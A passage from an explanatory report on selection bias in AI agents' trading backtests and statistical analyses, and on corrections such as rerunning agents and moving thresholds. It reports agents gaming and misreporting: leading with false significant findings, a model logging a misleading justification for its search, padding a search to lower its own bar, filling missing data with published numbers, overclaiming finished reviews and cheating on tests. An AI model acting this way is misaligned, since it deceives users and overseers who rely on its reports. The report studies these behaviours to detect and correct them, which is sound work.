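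In *The Alpha Illusion*, a May 2026 review of trading agents, Ye, Han and colleagues argue more broadly that the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish real predictive ability from the effects of memory, missing trading costs and noise in short tests (quoted by harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*). They add that the confidence a model expresses in words is not a probability anyone can trade on, which would remain a problem even in a clean test. They recommend using language models to extract information from documents and leaving forecasts, risk and trade sizes to separate programs. Their argument is about the limits of the evidence and doesn't show that no agent has skill.

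Remembering text about the test period should make agents look better than they are, which strengthens the negative results. FINSABER notes that its models had probably read about much of the test period and still did worse than buying and holding. The same may apply to Gençay's agents, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had probably seen text about at least some of the years from 2022 to 2025.

For a user who gets a good backtest, the model's memory is harder to deal with than luck, because a holdout rules out memory only if it begins after the model's training cutoff. With a new model, that may leave a few months of data. Wang had 75 announcements that came after every model's cutoff, and an agent would have needed to call more than 62.7% of them correctly to show any skill. Hiding names and dates allows a longer test, but a model might still recognize a famous crash from the pattern of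 prices.

### Positive results and live trading

Some agents have done well with company names hidden. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, four language-model agents score anonymized companies, and another program uses the scores to trade. The system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 from January to the start of August 2025, with a reported margin of 0.22. That margin covers only the variation between 20 versions of the system, trained with different random seeds and tested on the same seven months. The luck of those months has a standard error of about 1.3, so the result is encouraging but only about one standard error above zero. The system also did less well in steadily rising markets.

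*VST* tested eight methods of finding trading signals in Chinese shares on an untouched holdout, with more mixed results. Only the paper's own method had a positive median return, and none had a median return above the benchmark. These figures came from a single run and left out trading costs.

Live trading removes both memory and leaks, because the future hasn't happened yet. Zhang cites one favourable study, in which Chen and Pu recorded an agent's daily scores for shares in real time and found that the scores predicted returns. The largest live record, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), is unfavourable. It covers two groups of agents. One traded real cryptocurrency for 3,505 user-funded accounts over 21 days in early 2026, and the other ran from June to August, mostly with simulated money. According to Zhang, neither group showed any ability to predict the direction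 of prices, and rules about the size and handling of orders affected the agents' behaviour more than the choice of model did. Three weeks is far too short to judge one agent. Thousands of accounts provide more evidence, but those in the first group all used the same model to trade the same 12 tokens, so they shared much of their luck.

Picking the winner of a live contest between agents also brings back selection bias. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a platform where models from ten families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, trade currencies under identical conditions. If ten such traders had no skill and their returns were independent, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 after a year.

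Most of the models in the negative studies are also weaker than the best ones of late 2026. FINSABER used versions of GPT-4o, Gençay's main searches used GPT-4.1, and Wang tested small and mid-sized models. Stronger models might propose better strategies, in which case their high scores would deserve a smaller discount. But unless those strategies were exceptionally good, showing that they were better would still take many years of new prices.

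## What happens when AI agents are asked for a significant finding?

Outside trading, users often want an agent to find a statistically significant result. The target is then a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed already used coding agents in their work.

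An agent is far more likely to get a significant finding by luck than a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. A worthless strategy has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of scoring 1.5 on five years of data, while a test for an effect that doesn't exist has a 1 in 20 chance of coming out significant. After 14 independent tests of this kind, at least one lucky result is more likely than not. A longer price history makes high Sharpe ratios rarer among worthless strategies, but more data doesn't make false significant findings rarer. The p-value already accounts for sample size, so the chance stays at 1 in 20 even with a million observations.

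Even a casual request can lead an AI agent to test many relationships and report the strongest. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code whether a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent ran every pairwise correlation and group comparison, then reported the strongest result, which was that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with eleven variables has 55 pairs, and the smallest of 55 independent p-values averages about 0.018 even if none of the variables are related.

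### False findings on data with no effects

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how often agents report significant findings, using 100 simulated datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and nine outcomes such as employment, earnings and health, recorded after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome, so any significant finding was false.

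According to the prompt, the team "needs one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was invited to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, but it wasn't asked for a low p-value. It was also asked to explain its choice and to discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding. The agent had to use a standard regression, specified in a codebook, but could choose the outcome, the participants and the control variables.

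The table shows the results for two OpenAI and two Anthropic models. The last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant finding.

| Agent | Led with a significant finding | Tests the report counted (median) | Report corrected for them | Opening of the report said the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 18% |
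| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 54% |

Testing each of the 18 outcome measures once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Reaching 98% takes about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must also have searched among subgroups or regression specifications. The tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agent's programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs produced significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

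The number of tests doesn't explain the differences between models, since Claude Opus 5.5 counted the most tests and had the fewest false findings. It must often have led with an insignificant result when it had significant ones to choose from. The two Claude models were also more candid about their findings. If we exclude reports that opened by saying the finding fails, for example because it is consistent with chance, the rate of false findings drops to about 25% for both Claude models, but only to 72% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 97% for GPT-6-Luna.

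Simulated data might encourage unusual behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published studies. To ensure there was no effect to find, they shuffled the real treatment in two of the studies and invented a treatment for the third. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

The corrections in earlier sections require either the number of trials or the results of every trial. Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice depends on the result. They can do this because an agent can repeat the task with no memory of its first attempt.

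1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with a p-value of p. The researcher keeps the code.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants.
3. The researcher runs the saved code on each subsample. If it gives a p-value of p or less, the subsample is favourable to the analysis.
4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, each analyse one subsample. Some get favourable subsamples and some get unfavourable ones.
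5. Each copy commits to its own analysis, then compares it with the original. Two analyses match if they use the same statistical model and test the same hypothesis.

The corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

where a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent picks the original analysis, and a₀ is the same share for the unfavourable ones. If there is no real effect, a fraction p of all datasets are favourable, so the bottom of the formula is the agent's overall chance of picking this analysis. The correction therefore multiplies p by a ratio, the chance of picking the analysis when it looks at least this good divided by the overall chance of picking it.

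If the agent would pick the analysis whatever the data showed, a₁ equals a₀, so the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If it picks the analysis only when the result is favourable, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1. For an agent that always reports the smallest of N independent p-values, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the adjustment behind Harvey and Liu's haircut. The new method extends that adjustment to searches where N is unknown.

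With 640 reruns for each finding, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings on the simulated data from 98% to 5.1%. With 240 reruns, it reduced them from 97% to 5.9% on the data from published studies. In the simulations, the agent picked its original analysis on 10% of favourable subsamples but 0.3% of the others. The median multiplier was 19, so a typical finding would need a p-value below about 0.003 to remain significant.

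The corrected test also misses some real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a programme that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, and the corrected test detected it 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The corrected test did worse partly because the agent sometimes chose an outcome that the programme didn't affect.

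### Two published datasets

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to real questions. The first dataset comes from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among analyses that it could justify. It reported that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

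In the reruns, the agent chose this analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Putting these rates into the formula gives 0.025 × 0.126 / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072), or 0.043, which is 1.72 times the original p-value. This estimate is below 0.05, but it is uncertain because the number of reruns was limited. Its upper bound is 0.052, so the finding is no longer significant by the paper's own test.

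The agents selected results through their choices of method. They could measure employment in several ways, and either allow for differences between restaurant chains or ignore them. They chose an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Yet a stronger model judged 98.5% of their analyses methodologically sound. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by an analyst's lack of skill from errors caused by pressure towards a particular result. Better technique would not prevent the second kind, because every option the agent chooses between may be defensible.

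Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, chose its original analysis on about 90% of both kinds of subsample from the same data, so its p-value of 0.041 needed no correction. In 97% of reruns it explicitly declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of reruns, so memory of the study might have guided its choice. Disguising the data reduced these mentions to 11% and left the multiplier at 1.01, so memory is probably not the main explanation.

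The second dataset contains survey answers from about 155,000 people in 46 countries. In the prompt, a fictional team that favoured more open immigration asked the agent whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state and told it to "lead with the most compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna tested six measures of support and found that all six were negatively related to immigration. It chose the clearest result, which was that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to think that the government should support the unemployed (p = 0.012).

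During this search the agent chose the analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and only 32 of 500 others, a multiplier of 2.42, so it was misleading when it logged that it was doing a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". The finding remains significant after correction, with a p-value of 0.030, and here the upper bound stays below 0.05.

### Assumptions and cost

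The method requires data that can be split into independent units, such as people, restaurants or countries. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series from its scope. The method therefore can't correct the backtests in earlier sections, where each day's prices depend on the previous day's.

It also assumes that the agent's choices depend on the results in about the same way in a subsample as in the full dataset. In theory, subsamples should be small, because large ones would share too many of the features that attracted the agent to the analysis. But an effect that influences the agent's choice in the full data may not be visible in a tenth of it, the subsample size used in the simulations. The subsamples from the two published datasets were larger, at 37% and 35% of the data, so those corrections are rougher.

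The correction also requires the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, the agent never chose it again in any rerun, so the correction gave no estimate. Requests like "find me something interesting" make this problem worse because they lead to many different analyses. Finally, the method assumes that the agent writes correct code and describes and compares its analyses accurately. For the restaurant data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check the comparisons.

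The reruns take most of the time. Choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the code for it. The restaurant finding needed 3,000 reruns and the immigration finding 1,000. A small pilot can show whether to do more of the reruns on favourable or unfavourable subsamples, and allocating them this way reduced the number needed by a factor of three to five.

The method corrects for the agent's search but not for comparisons the user has already made, so the most important assumption for a user is that the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the data. Suppose a user has compared 45 subgroups, noticed that a programme seems to help women over 50 (p = 0.02) and asked an agent to test that effect. Every rerun will choose the same analysis, so the multiplier is 1 and the corrected p-value is still 0.02. But if the subgroups were independent and the programme had no effect,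 there was a 60% chance that at least one subgroup would have a p-value of 0.02 or lower.

Ordinary conversation with an agent violates the same assumption. If a user reads the first report and then asks the agent to try a different outcome, the new prompt depends on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude such feedback because nobody can make the user forget the report and repeat the process on other data.

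### Why the agents' own corrections aren't enough

Agents often correct for multiple testing without being told to. In the table above, three of the four models did this for nearly all of their significant findings. However, they always returned the uncorrected p-value as the result, and they gave the corrected value near the start of only 7% to 25% of these reports. A user who reads the whole report may learn that the finding is doubtful, but a program that collects the agent's results will record only the uncorrected p-value.

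Moving the corrected value to the top would not solve the problem, because the agent counts only the tests it happened to run. In the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and corrected for them with Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data it counted from 6 to 194 tests, and at least a quarter of the reruns chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. A valid correction of this kind has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently. The reruns produced 129 such analyses, and multiplying 0.027 by 129 gives more than 1, so the corrected p-value is 1. The rerun method gives a p-value of 0.053.

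Even a complete list fixed in advance provides a weaker guarantee than a user might expect. Suppose an agent tests two unrelated outcomes, and reports earnings unless the p-value for health is below 0.05, in which case it reports health. If neither effect is real, doubling every p-value keeps false findings below 5% of all reports. But half of the health reports will still be significant after doubling, because the agent reports health only when its p-value is already below 0.05. That happens in 5% of datasets, so the correct multiplier for a health report is 20. An earnings report needs almost no correction.

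The agents' corrections can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets that had a true effect on employment and for which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same correct analysis. The agent corrected for 18 tests in 40 cases and made no correction in nine, which left 30 of the 49 findings significant. When the same p-values were instead compared with those the agent reported for this analysis when there was no effect, 39 findings were significant.

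### How much does the wording matter?

In one experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues changed only the instruction. They gave GPT-6-Luna a fixed menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and one of three rules for choosing among them. All three rules led to the same analysis of the full dataset, with a p-value of 0.026.

| Rule for choosing what to report | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
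| A regression named in advance, whatever it shows | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| The most negative of the 108 | 1.38 | 0.035 |
| The named regression if it is significantly negative, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.37 |

The third report is almost worthless as evidence, but a reader who saw only the reports could not tell the three apart. The second rule needs surprisingly little correction, probably because the regressions overlap so much that when one looks good, most of the others do too.

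Assigning an agent a side now seems to affect its findings much less than telling it what to select. In an earlier study, Jiacheng Miao and co-authors gave agents personas that were for or against immigration, and many of the agents found significant results for their own side. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with the model from that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of 18 agents with the anti-immigration persona and nine of 19 with the pro-immigration persona reached the matching conclusion. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agents did. But GPT-6-Luna reported false findings 98% of the time when asked for something compelling.

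Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared both kinds of instruction on a similar question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on data that 73 teams of human researchers had analysed. A prompt that described the researcher as opposed to immigration changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions, whereas human researchers who opposed immigration had tended to produce estimates that matched their views.

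An explicit instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates stayed essentially the same, so checking only the estimates would have missed the change. The agent left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. It had many results to choose from, since a typical run with the neutral prompt produced about 53 estimates, of which about ten were significantly negative.

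This result is consistent with the false findings in the simulated trial, although selection affected a different output. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a single finding, so selection lowered the p-value the agent reported. Alizadeh and colleagues collected every estimate as well as a written conclusion, so selection could affect only the conclusion.

A third study seems at first to show resistance. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code from 54 published papers and set them 221 tasks, most of which involved recovering a published result. In one version, the agents also got the paper and were told to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. Codex improved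 mainly because it gave up less often when the code failed to run.

But on nearly all of these tasks the published result was also the correct answer, so an agent that searched until it matched the paper would have scored as well as one that ran the code faithfully. The exceptions were ten tasks where data was missing and the correct answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Without the paper or the instruction, both agents got all ten right. With both, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex, and the agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper.

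The instruction may not have caused Claude Code's errors, because access to the paper alone had already reduced its accuracy on these tasks to 63%. Access to the paper alone reduced Codex's accuracy only to 90%, so the instruction probably did contribute to its errors. These figures are rough because they come from ten tasks with three runs of each.

The new instruction may have worked on Codex because it sounded like a normal request for a robustness check. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a Stanford working paper by Samuel Asher and co-authors, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), which found that agents usually behave consistently under normal prompts. Their behaviour can change when a prompt presents trying many specifications as a legitimate way to explore the data. The prompt for the simulated trial similarly invited the agent to explore the data and asked for a "defensible" finding.

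The studies differ in wording, model and freedom, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the three. Comparisons within a study are more informative. In the simulated trial, every model received the same prompt and data, yet false findings ranged from 54% to 98%. The effect of freedom is easiest to see with GPT-6-Luna. Its multiplier was typically 19 in the simulated trial, where it could choose any outcome and any group of participants. On the restaurant data, where the user specified the outcome and the general method, it was only 1.72, even though that prompt asked more directly for a statistically compelling result.

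How much choice a task allows may also explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection on the restaurant data but led with a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials. The restaurant question has a standard analysis, which Sonnet chose nine times out of ten. A request for one compelling finding among 18 outcome measures has no such default, so even an agent that prefers not to choose by p-value needs some other reason to put one result first.

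## Can the correction be made part of the agent's goal?

A target score of 1.5 stays the same whether the agent tries ten strategies or ten thousand. The user could instead ask for a score better than luck would typically produce in as many trials as the agent has run so far. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) tried this with the trading system from *What survives honest evaluation?*. That earlier paper corrected scores only after each search ended.

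### A threshold that changes with every trial

After each trial, a program recalculates the threshold from the trial ledger:

threshold = √max(V, V_min) × K(N)

N is the number of trials so far, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and K(N) is the factor given earlier for the expected best of N trials. V_min is a minimum that the researcher fixes in advance, and setting V_min to zero gives the simplest version of the rule. For 100 independent worthless strategies on five years of data, the threshold is 1.13, as before.

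The program accepts a candidate only if it beats the best so far and exceeds the threshold, which is calculated with the candidate's own score included. When the search ends, the program rechecks the accepted candidate using the complete ledger. If nothing passes, the program reports "no certifiable discovery".

This rule only requires a strategy's score to exceed the best score expected from luck, so it is more lenient than the deflated Sharpe ratio test, which requires 95% confidence that the strategy's true ratio exceeds that threshold. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies passes this rule about 43% of the time. The winner of Gençay's earlier experiment would also have passed, although its ratio on new data was only 0.18.

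### Lowering the threshold with mediocre trials

An agent can lower a threshold that depends on its own trials. Suppose the ledger holds 100 trials and the agent adds one whose score equals their average. The new trial adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but the program now divides that sum by 100 instead of 99. The variance falls by 1% and the standard deviation by about 0.50%. K(N) rises by only 0.14%, so the threshold falls by about 0.36%, from 1.132 to 1.128.

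Gençay derives an approximate formula for this effect:

relative change in threshold ≈ −(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

It is negative whenever N is at least 3. For N = 100 it gives −0.39%, close to the exact figure.

One such trial hardly changes the threshold, but 30 would lower it to 1.03, whereas 30 more independent worthless strategies would typically have raised it to 1.17. A strategy that scores 1.1 would fail if the agent tested it after the first 100 trials but pass if it did so after adding the 30 padding trials.

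The padding doesn't need to score exactly average, because after 100 trials any candidate within about 0.85 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold. About 60% of normally distributed scores fall in that range, so most trials in an honest search also lower the threshold. It still rises on average because the rarer extreme scores raise it by much more.

To see how much damage padding could do, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-copies with roughly average scores after trial 30. The system rejects exact duplicates but counts near-copies as trials. Without a defence, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18.

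There is little evidence that agents do this by themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see an unprotected threshold, 69% of its candidates were near-copies (returns correlated at least 0.95 with those of an earlier trial), compared with 65% when it saw only the scores. Each group had only three runs, and the difference almost disappears if the cutoff is 0.90 or 0.99.

### Two defences

The first defence is the minimum variance, V_min, which Gençay set at 0.12 using only data from earlier searches. In the example above, this minimum takes effect after about 66 average-scoring trials, when the threshold has fallen to 0.94. After that, more padding raises the threshold, because only K(N) still changes. In the replayed searches, the minimum reduced the median fall from 0.18 to 0.05.

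A user could raise the minimum to 0.20, the variance that luck alone gives independent strategies over five years. The threshold would then never fall below the expected best score of N worthless strategies. But it would be too strict for strategies that share much of their luck, because their scores are closer together.

The second defence is for the program to keep the threshold at its highest value so far, so that padding can't lower it. However, this gives an agent with an accepted strategy a reason to test dull variations instead of running risky experiments. Suppose the accepted strategy scored 1.2, the threshold is 1.13, and the agent's next idea scores −2. That score widens the spread and raises the threshold to about 1.24, so the accepted strategy will fail the final check.

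Gençay considers this remaining incentive mild. Dull variations use up trials and can't set a new record, and a user can look for them in the ledger. Still, a user who wants the agent to explore unusual ideas would penalize it for some of its failures.

### What the threshold changed

Gençay ran 53 searches, most of them with about 100 trials. The system reported a strategy in all 16 searches without the threshold, but reported "no certifiable discovery" in 36 of the 37 searches with it.

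The strategies themselves were no better. When a run rejected every strategy, Gençay still tested one on later data, either the last to have passed temporarily or, if none had, the one the search started from.

| Search | Median out-of-sample Sharpe ratio without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| US shares, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 39 funds, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
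| Exploratory search using company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Every strategy's 95% interval included zero, with or without the threshold. This is consistent with the 36 refusals but doesn't show they were right. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would usually have looked no different from a worthless one. The runs also searched the same few sets of prices, so they amount to far fewer than 37 separate tests.

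The one accepted strategy came from GPT-4.1's search of US shares. Its out-of-sample ratio was 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Gençay takes this as a sign that the rule discriminates between candidates. It shows that the rule can accept a strategy, but holding all the shares equally over the same years would have produced about the same ratio.

In about three-quarters of the runs with the threshold, the language model was not given it. The model proposed strategies as before, and a separate program decided whether to report one. These experiments therefore show that the correction can be built into the system around an agent, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when the model itself pursues a corrected target.

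### Stopping early

In three runs, Gençay added a rule that stopped the search once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row. The searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80. Another rule, which gave the agent a budget that shrank with every trial and grew whenever a candidate passed, never stopped a search early.

Stopping so soon saves money if none of the candidates is good. But in the earlier population, one candidate in 40 had a true ratio above 0.4. If good candidates are that rare, the first eight have only about an 18% chance of including one. Gençay's experiments can't show how often early stopping misses a good strategy, because nobody knows whether the searches contained any.

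### How many different strategies did the agent try?

The early trials were also more varied than the later ones. None of the candidates in the shortened searches were near-copies, but in full searches without the threshold, near-copies typically made up 62% of candidates for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Gençay estimated the effective number of trials in two ways. One method looks for separate patterns in the candidates' returns, and by that measure about 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. The other uses the average correlation ρ between pairs of candidates:

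effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

An average correlation of just 0.05 reduces 100 trials to about 17. For the full-length searches, this method gave between 10 and 32.

The live threshold still counts every trial. Using the effective number of trials instead would have lowered it by 0.19 to 0.36, but would also have made padding more powerful. Near-copies raise the average correlation, which reduces the effective number, and they also narrow the spread of scores, so both parts of the threshold would fall.

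Only one run in 37 passed a rule that a search of independent worthless strategies would pass about 43% of the time. The similarity of the trials may partly explain this difference. Trading costs are another likely reason, since they push the scores of many worthless strategies below zero.

Newer agents differ in how widely they search. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026), four models spent seven rounds developing rules for ranking Chinese shares, using data from 2022 and 2023. The models' candidate rules looked about equally good on those years. On data from 2024 and 2025, the strongest model's selected rules scored 74.7 out of 100 and the weakest model's scored 26.2. The better models had proposed more varied ideas in each round. With only four models, some other strength that accompanied variety may explain the scores, but a count of trials would not have shown the difference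 at all.

### How often does a strict rule reject something real?

To measure missed discoveries, researchers have to know which candidates are good, so *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* plants strategies with a known advantage among worthless ones. To pass, a candidate needs a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95%, calculated for 40 trials. It must also make money in at least three of four sub-periods, remain profitable without its five best days, and have enough observations.

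The table shows results from simulations built on the real price movements of 29 Chinese funds, with 400 searches at each strength of the planted strategies. The second column converts that strength to a user's five years of data.

| Average t-statistic of the planted strategies | True Sharpe ratio giving the same t-statistic over five years | Searches in which the rules accepted a planted strategy | Searches in which the top scorer was a planted strategy |
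|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 1% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 7% | 81% |
| 2.5 | 1.12 | 39% | 98% |
| 4.0 | 1.79 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

With five years of data, the rules would almost always reject a strategy about as good as the US stock market. Picking the top scorer found a planted strategy far more often than the rules did. But if few real candidates are good, this comparison makes picking the top scorer look better than it is. In the study's fully synthetic simulations, five of the 40 candidates had a real advantage. If only one in a hundred did, the top scorer would more often be a worthless strategy that scored well by luck.

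A rule that rejects nearly everything will make few false discoveries even if it can't tell good strategies from bad. The study therefore compares its rules with a biased coin that accepts the top scorer as often as they do. In one synthetic simulation, with an average t-statistic of 1.44, the top scorer was worthless in 24% of searches, so 24% of the coin's acceptances would be false in the long run. The rules made about 19 acceptances in that simulation, and none were false. But with even weaker strategies, 40% of their few acceptances were false.

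The study also found that strict rules can fail without anyone noticing. At first they rejected every planted strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4.0, because the calculation used total returns. Market movements were about three times as large as the movements specific to each strategy and hid its advantage. Once the calculation used returns above the market's, the rules accepted a planted strategy in 98% of searches where the t-statistic was 4.0. A user who had seen only "nothing found" would probably have assumed that none of the candidates was any good.

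These figures don't apply directly to Gençay's threshold, because the rules behind them are stricter and use a fixed count of 40 trials instead of one that changes during the search. Gençay planted no good strategies, so nobody knows how many the moving threshold would reject. Users could test their own system by adding a strategy with a known advantage to simulated prices and seeing whether the system accepts it.

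### A budget for false discoveries

Some moving thresholds come with a formal guarantee that limits the rate of false discoveries. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses one called LORD, which treats the acceptable rate as a budget. Each test uses up part of the budget and each discovery adds to it, so the p-value threshold falls during a run of failures. In an example with five hypotheses, the second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails the LORD threshold for that test, 0.0025.

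Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. With a fixed p-value threshold of 0.05, 41% of the discoveries were false. LORD reduced this to 1.1%, but it also reduced the share of true effects detected from 64% to 29%.

Padding the search with failures doesn't help under LORD, because failures make the next test stricter. An agent could instead pad the search with effects already known to be real, since each discovery adds to the budget.

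The guarantee also requires that the agent's earlier results don't affect later p-values. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own portion of the validation data. Dividing five years of prices among 100 strategies would leave fewer than 13 trading days for each.

### Who keeps the ledger?

Both Gençay's threshold and LORD need a complete record of trials, so the agent shouldn't be able to choose what goes into it. In Gençay's system, the agent can't run an unrecorded trial. A second program recomputes every decision from the ledger, and Gençay requires the results to match the originals exactly. Sargsyan's software makes it impossible to test a hypothesis without updating the budget.

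An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions on average. Many of these omissions are harmless, since a typical session had 59 actions and few users would want them all listed. But a user who needs the number of trials can't assume that the report includes it.

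Agents' reports can also be misleading about whether the work was finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't disclose the unread files.

Some newer models disclose this more often. *MExAS* (2026) tested agents on exhaustive searches of document collections. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged that its search might be incomplete. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.1-Sol or GPT-6-Astra, did so in 16 of 200.

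The people who build these systems don't always disclose their searches either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reviewed 24 systems and found that 67% came with a stated number of attempts and a rule for selecting results.

### Is the agent allowed to find nothing?

The user originally asked for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1.5, which leaves the agent no acceptable answer if no such strategy exists. Some systems discourage negative answers even more strongly. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for an AI that supervises research agents. If an agent reports negative results and wants to change direction before its allotted period ends, the supervisor must refuse "unless the direction is genuinely impossible to continue".

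Giving agents an alternative to cheating can greatly change their behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When the agents could stop and ask for human help, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These are older models, and cheating on a test is different from reporting a lucky result, but in both cases the agent needs an acceptable way to say that it has failed.

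Permission may not be enough if success is rewarded much more than an honest failure. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a company that can spend $10 million on a trial of a drug it knows to be useless. The drug has a 5% chance of passing the statistical test by luck, whatever approval is worth. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million.

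Someone training an agent could apply this idea by deducting points for each attempt and limiting the reward for a lucky success. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to do this when the agent can stop whenever it likes. It uses a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If there is no real effect, the measure averages at most 1 whatever stopping rule the agent uses, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the agent loses 1 point for starting and gains 20 points when the evidence reaches 20, it can't expect a net gain from a worthless strategy.

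The agent has to accept these terms before the data arrive, so they can't cover five years of prices that it has already searched. They could apply to returns earned after the agent has committed to a strategy, but evidence would build up slowly. Even if the strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, reaching 20 would take about six years on average.

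## Which corrections carry over to goals outside trading?

Finance researchers developed their corrections for strategies scored on past prices, but a user may want an agent to train a more accurate model, write a program that passes certain tests or increase a company's sales. Whether the corrections still work depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Error that remains if it fails |
|---|---|
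| Someone can count the trials | The winning score contains an unknown amount of luck |
| Someone can estimate how far luck spreads the scores | The threshold lets lucky candidates through or rejects good ones |
| Scores use only information available at the time | Leakage inflates the score, possibly by far more than luck could |
| The future resembles the sample | A candidate that really was good stops working |
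| The metric measures what the user wants | The candidate keeps its high score and still disappoints |

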